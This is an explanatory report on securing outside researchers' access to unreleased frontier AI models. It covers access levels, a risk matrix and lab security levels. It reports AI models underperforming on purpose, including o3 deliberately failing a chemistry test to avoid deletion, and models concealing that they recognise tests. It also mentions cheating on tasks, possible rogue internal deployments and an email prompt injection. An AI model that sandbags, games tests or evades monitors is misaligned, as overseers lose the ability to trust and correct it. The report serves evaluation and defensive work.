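# Security requirements for giving independent researchers access to unreleased frontier AI models

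## What access to an unreleased model involves

AI laboratories test their models before release, and since 2023 several have let outside researchers take part. Their involvement can range from a few weeks of querying an unreleased model to months in the lab's offices with access to training records and monitoring data. Each arrangement opens another route to the model, the lab's trade secrets and abilities that the lab blocks for ordinary users. What the lab and the researchers must secure depends on how much the researchers can see and do.

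### The basic terms

An unreleased model is one that the lab has not made available to the public. The term includes checkpoints, which are versions the lab saves partway through training. For example, OpenAI has agreed to let the nonprofit evaluator METR sample checkpoints from its largest run of reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns from rewards), according to terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

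Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without the lab. Some developers publish their weights, which anyone can then download and retrain for another purpose. Labs with closed models keep the weights private and sell access to the models' outputs.

Labs often hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, from users. When OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research measured how often models withheld or distorted information, their results depended on reading and trusting that text, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

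Safeguards-off access lets a tester use a model without its filters or refusal training, so that the tester can measure everything the model can do. METR had such access, called "railfree", when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, according to a comment under *Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from mid-2026.

Three further labels describe how far a tester can see into the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report that the Royal United Services Institute published with Google's support, define them in the usual way:

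- Black-box access shows only outputs. The outside groups that tested an early version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 had a chat window and a programming interface, and nothing behind them.
- Grey-box access adds some internal signals. A researcher might see the score that the model gave to every candidate for the next word, including the ones it did not write.
- White-box access opens the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development documents. A researcher could then trace a deceptive answer to the part of the network that produced it and look for its origin in the training data.

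These labels omit much, including whom the tester may talk to and for how long. They also don't fit well with the newest arrangement, the embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the lab's systems with nearly the same access as employees. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that METR's team at Anthropic has this status but is not allowed to see the model's architecture.

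### Who takes part

The lab holds the model's weights and usually decides who gets access. The evaluators are a small group of private organizations with different specialities. METR measures how much work AI systems can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), asks that evaluators have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company they assess. Experts told Reuters they were worried that labs pick their own reviewers, which neither condition addresses.

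Academic researchers seldom have a contract with a lab, so their access depends on its general policy. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found these policies varied widely between the major companies, some of which gave outsiders almost no access to non-public models.

Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has focused on national security since 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what such a tester can contribute, though it is the company's own account of a collaboration it was proud of. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and learned how the system fitted together before its public release.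 Later it attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. These looked useless to an attacker on their own, but combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, they let CAISI's team take over the session about half the time.

### Studying a model and working with one

Outside researchers want access for two reasons, which people often confuse. Some want to assess whether the model could help somebody build a weapon, whether it behaves deceptively, and whether its safeguards hold under attack. Others want to use it as a research assistant on safety problems that may be unrelated to that model.

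Studying a model and using it as an assistant call for different access. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* points out that people who study models benefit most from tools for retraining them, a view of their internals, and the ability to write the start of a model's reply and see how it continues. Someone who wants an assistant can do without most of this, but needs to be able to use the strongest available model heavily and without constant refusals.

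The essay itself makes the case for the assistant. Its author worries about a "model access gap" between a lab's employees and everyone else who works on AI safety, and expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Today a lag of that size costs little. The author argues that it will cost much more if progress keeps accelerating, and the reasoning is simple enough to write down. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best internal model speeds up research at time T, and let δ be the outsiders' lag. The insiders' relative advantage is then

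U(T) / U(T − δ).

For any fixed lag, this ratio stays the same if U grows exponentially and rises if U grows faster than that. With numbers from a forecasting model by the group AI Futures, the essay puts the speed-up in software research in February 2029 at 84 times for insiders and 9 times for people three months behind, an advantage of about nine to one. Three months later the figures are 1,700 and 84, or about twenty to one.

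Those figures come from a forecast and depend mostly on its assumption of faster-than-exponential growth. The author also expects them to overstate the gap, since many outsiders work in fields where AI helps less than it does in software. The weaker claim, that a fixed delay hurts more when progress is faster, doesn't depend on these figures.

Delay is only one source of the gap. The author most fears that labs will stop releasing their best models at all, and puts perhaps a 10% chance on the mid-2026 generation being the last that nearly anyone can buy. Price, usage limits and the lack of retraining tools are lesser concerns. The author also doubted that safeguards were holding outsiders back, but some commenters reported otherwise. One researcher wrote that cyber safeguards had become a "huge issue" for work on controlling AI systems. Another, who does strategy research at the institute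 Forethought, found that Anthropic's Fable model often refused to help review documents. According to a further comment, Apollo Research had no version of Fable without the filters on AI research. These are individual reports from the first days of a new model, so they cannot show how common the problem was, but they come from the people the essay is about.

Another commenter argues that because only one company can lead at a time, most people able to do useful safety work will be outside it, including those at rival labs. Even inside the leading company, management may limit the best model to a shrinking group of people.

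The security objection is that every outsider with access to an unreleased model is another person whom spies can target and who might misuse the model. Retraining tools add to the risk because they can leak commercial secrets and help users train away safeguards. The same commenter replies that labs will soon want systems that stay safe even when an adversary gets an employee's access, and that once these exist, adding outsiders will take little extra work. The commenter adds that if there are a fifth as many outsiders as employees with access, the total risk need not rise much. That holds only if outsiders' accounts and devices are about as hard to break into as employees'. There is some reason to doubt that they are. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys, though only to public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached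 nothing sensitive.

### Reliable findings and damaging leaks

The difficulty is greater for assessment, because the evidence that makes a finding reliable is often the material a lab most wants to protect. If a tester with black-box access asks a model for help with a cyberattack and gets none, the model may lack the skill, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the model may have detected the test and withheld an answer. To tell these explanations apart, the tester needs a version of the model without filters, access to its chain of thought, and perhaps its training records, which are much the same things a thief would want.

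Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that limited access, limited information and short deadlines can all reduce the rigour of an evaluation and the confidence it deserves. Time was short when three outside researchers investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so many records to review in that time that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

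Hurel and colleagues identify the risks to a lab as theft of the weights, reverse engineering, and tampering that degrades the model or its safety. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so their list reflects informed judgement about what could go wrong more than evidence from past incidents. They also describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which developers restrict access because the risks are poorly understood, and evaluators then lack the information to do their work.

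The same conflict arises again when evaluators publish their findings. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show evaluators the material and let them publish reasoned conclusions. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this had led to disputes over redactions.

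### Why a test just before release comes late

A lab has a working model well before customers do. During that time, a thief could steal the weights, and the lab's own staff may already be using the model to write code and run experiments with wide permissions. Most early testing took place in the weeks before launch, after these risks had begun, on the theory that a model becomes dangerous when the public gets it. METR rejected that theory in a January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

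For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR later assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents operate outside the company's control. The agents did not have the means to make such deployments hard to shut down, but METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

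Evaluators therefore need checkpoints, logs of internal use and the monitoring system's records, because they can learn little from a finished model on a test server about how agents behaved on the lab's own network in March. OpenAI has at least partly accepted this. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, one of the claims Apollo Research is to check is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This access increases the security risk, since the logs can expose source code and research plans as well as the model's behaviour.

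### From occasional tests to embedded evaluators, 2023–2026

Early access arrangements were informal. In the first half of 2023, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. It was then called ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name that December. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it later described this work as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or commitments of access from any lab. Controls on individual researchers could also be loose. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* recalls that outsiders could get a key to the raw version of GPT-4 by sending a Slack message.

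Governments were the next to be offered access. In August 2024, OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, early access to its next frontier model, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

During 2025, outside researchers began studying the lab's reasoning about its model as well as the model itself. In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. The review examined the evidence behind the company's claims, including its alignment audits. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR, a similar exercise at OpenAI followed in October, with a colleague from the research group Redwood.

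By then the Hugging Face break-in had raised the political stakes. In September Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic announced METR's placement on 15 October. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Transluce and Goodfire had played a smaller part until then. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

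Sources disagree on whether this is the access Altman promised. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot "much more restrictive" than employee-level access. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees with NPR's description, because the engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

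## Choosing how much access to give, and what each level puts at risk

Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*. They found that lack of access often limited research, and that the access needed varied greatly between research areas. They therefore suggested giving researchers "minimal sufficient access", meaning enough for the research and no more, through an interface built for the purpose. To apply that rule, a lab has to know what each kind of access can reveal about a model and what it exposes to theft or misuse.

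### Model access, information and time

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way to describe what an evaluator receives, separating access to the model, information about it, and time. Among other things, they hoped to make the EU's standard of "appropriate" access more specific.

This scheme uses the familiar labels for model access, but its black-box access covers more than the name suggests, including access with safeguards off. The tester sees only what the model writes, but may query checkpoints, use a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse, read the raw chain of thought, and switch the safety filters on and off.

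Grey-box access adds fine-tuning, which means retraining the model on the tester's own examples, and log-probabilities, which show how likely each word was under the model. White-box access adds activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, and gradients, which show how small changes to the network would affect the result. A lab can provide all of these from its own servers, so it can grant even white-box access without giving testers a copy of the weights.

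Information covers the training data, the settings of the finished product, the company's own test results and its safety measures. A company can disclose each in more or less detail. For test results, it might say only whether its own conflict with the evaluator's, describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports with transcripts. Time ranges from no access before release to more than 20 working days.

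Charnock and colleagues combine these into three Access Levels, each of which includes the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries to the model and its checkpoints; helpful-only version; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's data; control over how the model picks words; log-probabilities; filter responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the tester's own objective; direct access to the filters |
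| Information | System prompt and tools; topics in the training data; statements about internal results; design and performance of the filters | Tool configurations and sampling settings; detailed account of internal test methods | Composition of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
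| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

A company can mix the levels, and some arrangements, such as METR's placement at Anthropic, fit none of them.

The labels also mean different things to different authors. Hurel and colleagues adopted AL1 to AL3, but they put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. Hurel and colleagues also count reading the weights as part of AL3. If an agreement promised only "AL1 access", the two sides could disagree about whether the tester may read the model's reasoning. Listing each function in the agreement is safer.

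### How too little access hides a danger

Limits on model access, information and time can each cause a false negative, where the test misses a dangerous ability the model has.

With black-box access the tester has to learn about the model by sampling its answers. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time somebody asks. The chance that n independent attempts all miss it is

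(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand, a tester who tries 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of seeing nothing, and needs about 3,000 attempts to bring that down to 5%. A product with millions of users would produce the same answer many times a day. Log-probabilities offer a shortcut. The probability of a particular answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its successive words,

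P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

so the tester can calculate it without waiting for the answer to turn up. This works only for wordings that the tester thought to check, and a dangerous answer can take many forms.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, so more sampling does not reveal it unless the tester's prompts include that trigger. Charnock and colleagues consider backdoors very hard to find from outputs, even for a tester who has the full dataset and the model's specification.

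Missing information causes a different kind of error, in which testers underestimate the model. If a model fails a question about pathogens because of an instruction in its system prompt, a tester who can't read the prompt will mistake the failure for inability. A model can also perform much better inside a well-built agent program, so a tester who doesn't know what tools the finished product has may measure a weaker system than the one customers will get. Results from the company's own tests help, because a large gap between the company's scores and the tester's suggests that somebody tested badly. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which was useful but didn't let METR see where the internal tests were weak.

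Short deadlines make both problems worse. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. They use public benchmarks and basic prompting instead, which find the obvious problems. Extra information helps little if the team has no time to read it. Log-probabilities can save some time because they reduce the number of samples needed, but most other forms of deeper access take longer to use.

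The direction of these effects is fairly clear, but their size is not. The evidence for white-box methods comes from models with public weights, and no outside evaluator had piloted these methods on a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Which questions need internal signals

Apollo Research, in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), makes the strongest public case for deeper access. Apollo is concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently because of it. A deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless during evaluation and behave harmfully after release.

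Models sometimes mention in their chain of thought that they seem to be in a test. Apollo calls this "verbalized" awareness, and testers who can read the reasoning can count how often it occurs. To find out whether it affects behavior, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing the passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate run, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The belief that it was being tested therefore made o3 considerably less likely to act covertly.

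A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic looked for this in its Mythos Preview model using probes (small detectors trained on a network's activations) and a tool that puts activations into words. It found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. In later work with a related tool, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

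Apollo concludes from this that outside evaluators need access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It adds that if a lab uses a "steered" version of its model, with the signals of test awareness suppressed, outsiders should have an equivalent. Apollo would benefit from this access, but readers can check its evidence against the questions that evaluators ask.

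Many of those questions concern ability, and researchers can largely answer them from outputs. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought. It estimated about 11 hours when it counted the model's cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and it trusted neither figure. Access to activations would not have helped much, because METR could already see the cheating and needed tasks that were harder to cheat on.

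The chain of thought is also useful for detecting behaviour that takes planning. METR (2025) studied models that used clues to reach their answers and found that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the text. A complicated scheme to sabotage a codebase should be detectable in the same way, unless the lab has trained the model to keep its reasoning looking clean.

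A model may recognise a test without any reasoning at all. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which researchers hid a note saying that they would delete models with high scores. The model, o3, worked out every answer correctly but submitted a failing score, and its reasoning revealed that it had done this on purpose. Newer models disclose less. O'Brien reports that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't notice one, and Apollo's argument for internal signals is convincing here.

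It is less convincing as an argument for white-box access in general. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary users do not have, but it did not require access to activations or weights. Testing a steered model can require just as little access, if the lab does the steering and the tester sees only the answers. Apollo also says that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. The figures it cites show that awareness is common enough to worry about and changed the behaviour of particular models, but not that it distorts every test. For example, a working exploit is clear evidence that a model can write one, even if the model knew it was being tested.

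Some questions can't be answered with access to the model alone. METR regarded GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. METR calls this concern "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because checking it requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Even an evaluator who could see all of the model's activations might be unable to tell without the training records.

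### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Most evaluators in 2025 had too little time even for AL1 under Charnock and colleagues' access levels. Outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers, largely from their own survey answers. OpenAI said its longest continuous period of outside testing for GPT-5 was two to three weeks. Google reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five for Grok 4. Charnock and colleagues, who worked from public documents, believed no company had allowed more than 20 working days. xAI's answer, if accurate, contradicts this, but outsiders can't check it because xAI did not name its evaluators. The institute found no mention of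 external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Even the figures for a single model can be hard to reconcile. METR says it received GPT-5 four weeks before release, which fits OpenAI's answer only if METR's access was interrupted or ended early. The length of access is also a poor measure of what an evaluator could do with it. Google's outside testers had higher usage limits than ordinary customers, while the Chinese developer Z.ai reported no limits.

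The depth of access varied less. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai all said the most they gave anyone was a helpful-only or base version of the model. Google turned off the filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of this is black-box access by Charnock and colleagues' definition. They found older examples of grey-box access at OpenAI, including fine-tuning on custom data and viewing log-probabilities, so they treated AL2 as the state of the art. Few evaluators seem to have had grey-box access to a new model.

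In 2026, access to information grew faster than access to models. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. To review the company's analysis of automated research, METR (2026) received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR says its February-to-March exercise with four developers involved "more direct access to non-public information" than earlier evaluations. In June, however, OpenAI still provided access to GPT-5.6 Sol through a programming interface, with the model's safeguards off and its reasoning visible. OpenAI also provided a technical guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR does not mention access to fine-tuning or activations.

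Even with Goodfire's placement at OpenAI, independent evaluators with white-box access remain rare.

Outside researchers can do little without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models with public weights.

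### Seven security risks of outside access

Hurel and colleagues sort labs' reasons for limiting access into seven categories and illustrate each with a recent incident, but most of the incidents did not involve evaluators.

- **Model theft** means obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, in which the thief trains a new model on the answers of the old one. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through mass automated queries.
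- **Capability reconstruction** means learning enough about the training methods and data to build something similar. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers.
- **Model manipulation** changes the model itself, for example by poisoning its training data or removing its safety controls. The change lasts, and everyone who later uses the altered model is affected.
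- **Safety bypass** leaves the model as it is and gets around its safeguards with a cleverly written request or with instructions hidden in a document. In 2025 researchers found that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private files.
- **Accidental exposure** requires no attacker. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, weights included, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.
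- **Credential compromise** means that someone steals a legitimate user's login. In August 2025 attackers took the access tokens of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to copy the data.
- **Access persistence** means that an account keeps working after the evaluation has ended. Hurel and colleagues' example is a folder that a contractor for Anthropic left open to the public, which is really a case of careless sharing.

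An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers the harm that may follow, such as a cyberattack carried out with the model's help.

The LLaMA leak is the case most like outside research, but Meta had given those researchers the weights themselves. The leak is therefore strong evidence of the danger of sending out copies, but it provides little evidence about the danger of letting someone query a model on the lab's servers.

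### The access–risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The ratings came from the same work with 39 experts, including frontier lab staff, evaluators and security specialists. That work centred on three online workshops between October and December 2025, and participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how risky outside access appears, although the report does not represent the company's views. The ratings cover private evaluators of closed models but not government testers.

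The report's summary has six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates reading a model's internals from changing them and also splits other types. A dash marks a combination that Hurel and colleagues did not rate.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence | Weaponisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
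| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | – |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – | Low |
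| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | Medium |

A "high" rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker but isn't the main route, and "low" means that it contributes indirectly. The ratings do not measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Querying a model and reading its weights are each rated "high" for at least one threat, but a successful jailbreak is a far smaller loss to a lab than a stolen model, so it makes no sense to add up the ratings in a row.

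According to the matrix, even black-box access carries risk, because anyone who can query a model can look for ways around its safeguards or collect answers to train a copy. Being able to read the model's internals makes theft easier, and access to training data reveals how the lab built the model. Hurel and colleagues worry most about the ability to change internals, because whoever has it can remove safety controls or plant a backdoor.

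The dashes in the matrix mark unrated cells, which a lab should not treat as safe. Hurel and colleagues say that stolen credentials and lingering accounts make every type of access more dangerous, yet they leave several of the cells for those risks unrated. Elsewhere in the report, they list credential compromise as a risk of access to tools, a category that includes login tokens, but that cell also has a dash.

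The two papers also differ on fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they call "clearly within reach" for companies today and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues place it among the ways of changing a model's internals, the row with the most "high" ratings. The risk depends largely on which copy the tester changes. If the lab fine-tunes a separate copy on its own servers and deletes it afterwards, the model that customers use doesn't change, which removes most of the manipulation risk. A tester could still train away the separate copy's safeguards and misuse it before it is deleted, so the lab has to plan for that even if it accepts Charnock and colleagues' more optimistic view.

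### A worked example: a model suspected of underperforming on purpose

In a hypothetical case, an unreleased model scores 40% on a test of dangerous biology knowledge. Its predecessor scored 55%, and the new model is better at everything else. The researchers suspect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). But a filter might have blocked some answers, the prompts might not suit the new model, or training might have removed some of the knowledge. The lab wants to know how much access the researchers need to identify the cause.

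With AL1 access, researchers can do a good deal to explain a low score. They can run the test again on the helpful-only version with the filters off, and if the score recovers, the safeguards explain the drop. They can read the raw chain of thought for signs like those in the o3 case. They can also ask the same questions with and without a note that high scores will lead to retraining. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, they need just under 400 answers under each condition, so a tight usage limit could leave them with too few. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a model that knew nothing would get about 25 right, and would get 12 or fewer by luck less than once in 500 tries. A model that scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

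The matrix rates bypassing the safeguards, the main risk here, as high and distillation as medium. A helpful-only version already has its safeguards removed, so the practical danger is that someone else gets into the account or that the transcripts leak, either of which would expose answers about dangerous biology.

The researchers need nothing more to conclude that the model is sandbagging if its reasoning reveals this or it reacts to the note. Finding neither sign does not yet rule out sandbagging, because the model may have recognised the test without showing it.

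AL2 lets researchers measure the ability regardless of the motive. They fine-tune a copy on correct answers to some of the questions and test it on the rest. A few dozen examples can get a model to use more of its existing ability but can't teach it much biology, so a large improvement on questions it has not seen suggests that it already had the knowledge. The researchers should run the same procedure on an older model whose ability they know, to see how much fine-tuning adds by itself. The security risk comes from creating a retrained copy without safeguards, which carries "high" ratings for bypass and weaponisation. The researchers can do without AL2's log-probabilities. If a model's reasoning includes a plan to fail, the model will give the right answer a low probability, so the log-probabilities would add little to the transcripts, and outsiders can use them to work out details of the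 architecture.

AL3 would let the researchers look for test awareness in the model's activations, suppress it and see whether the score rises. This comes closest to showing why the model did badly, but reading internals carries "high" ratings for theft and accidental exposure. Probes also take time to build. A signal that looks like test awareness may be something else, so the researchers would still need behavioural evidence to support the result.

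A dangerous-capability test has to establish what the model can do, which matters more to the release decision than why the model scored low. The minimum sufficient access is therefore AL1 with the helpful-only version and the raw chain of thought, followed by fine-tuning on a separate copy if the transcripts leave doubt. The lab can run the fine-tuning itself and return only the model's answers. The researchers don't need weights, activations, log-probabilities or training data. They need enough time for both stages, and the week that some evaluators had in 2025 would not have been enough.

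If the fine-tuned copy still scores 40%, it is less likely that the model is hiding its ability, but a model that does so may continue after a little retraining. The lab should then let the researchers query a steered version before it considers giving them the activations.

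## What the lab must secure first

Once a lab has decided how much access the researchers need, it has to make sure that neither they nor anyone who steals their logins can get more. Most of this work is on the lab's own systems, and a careful lab would do it even if it never gave outsiders access.

### Why an approved researcher is a possible insider threat

An insider threat is someone whose legitimate access could do damage, either because they misuse it or because somebody else has taken it over. This includes outside researchers with accounts on the lab's systems as well as employees. In April 2026, a group of unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentator's 2026 essay, this happened on the day Anthropic launched its limited release of the model.

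Choosing researchers carefully lowers the risk but can't remove it. Suppose that in a given year an intruder takes over account i with probability pᵢ and can then do damage Lᵢ. If the takeovers are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

and the expected damage is

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ.

As an example with invented figures, if each of a lab's 200 employees has a 1% chance of having their account taken over, the chance of at least one takeover is 87%. Adding ten outside researchers with a 3% chance each raises it only to 90%. The researchers add 15% to the expected damage if their accounts can reach as much as an employee's, but 1.5% if they can reach a tenth as much. Limiting what each account can reach therefore matters more than whether the lab admits five researchers or ten.

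Weak separation between internal systems makes limits on a researcher's access ineffective. An intruder with a researcher's login might start with only black-box access, through a page for querying the model. If the server behind that page also stores other teams' logs, the intruder can search them for a password. If that password belongs to an engineer who can copy checkpoints, the intruder can then get the weights. Hurel and colleagues include this kind of escalation in their map of attack paths and warn that attackers can use even low-risk access for reconnaissance.

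The threat may also come from the model itself. Anthropic now plans for the possibility that its own models will hack their way out of its systems, as well as for thieves trying to get in. Many of the same controls apply to both.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for a lab's security comes from RAND (2024), an American research institute. Each level on the scale describes the attacker that a system should be able to stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and asked how feasible various attacks would be for attackers of five strengths. They identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, an evaluator whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

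| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

None of the levels promises complete protection. RAND says an SL4 system can "likely" thwart its attackers but uses weaker wording for SL5, where one could "plausibly" claim this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, describes SL5 attackers as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. SL3 is the important threshold for outside access because it is the first level meant to withstand a malicious insider.

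The scale covers only the theft or copying of weights. RAND focused on weights because they are expensive to produce but cost little to misuse. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A model's architecture is harder to protect because more people need to know it and an engineer can memorize it.

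*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five-level security scale to algorithmic insights. It identifies 44 ways to steal them, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. Its main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the third level, a lab formally classifies its secrets, splits up its network and watches for insider risk. The top two levels may require isolated buildings, restrictions on travel and remote work, and years of preparation. Protecting the weights is not enough when an evaluator is embedded among the lab's researchers, because the evaluator is exposed to these insights as well.

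### What levels the labs meet

Labs do not publicly state their security levels, as a speaker noted in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the clearest judgement from 2026, putting the frontier companies at roughly SL3, but this is one commentator's estimate and is not based on an audit.

The same author credits Anthropic with some controls that come close to SL4. The company uses an allowlist so that machines run only approved programs, and it caps the rate at which data can leave. However, it enforces the cap in the network, and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic writes that it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in several areas, listing security first.

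The Mythos Preview breach is consistent with the SL3 estimate, because the intruders reportedly reached the model but are not reported to have taken its weights. Information about the model also leaked through a misconfigured Anthropic website system in March 2026, and the company exposed the source code of its Claude Code product later that month. A lab can evidently guard its weights reasonably well and still be careless with other things that outsiders would see.

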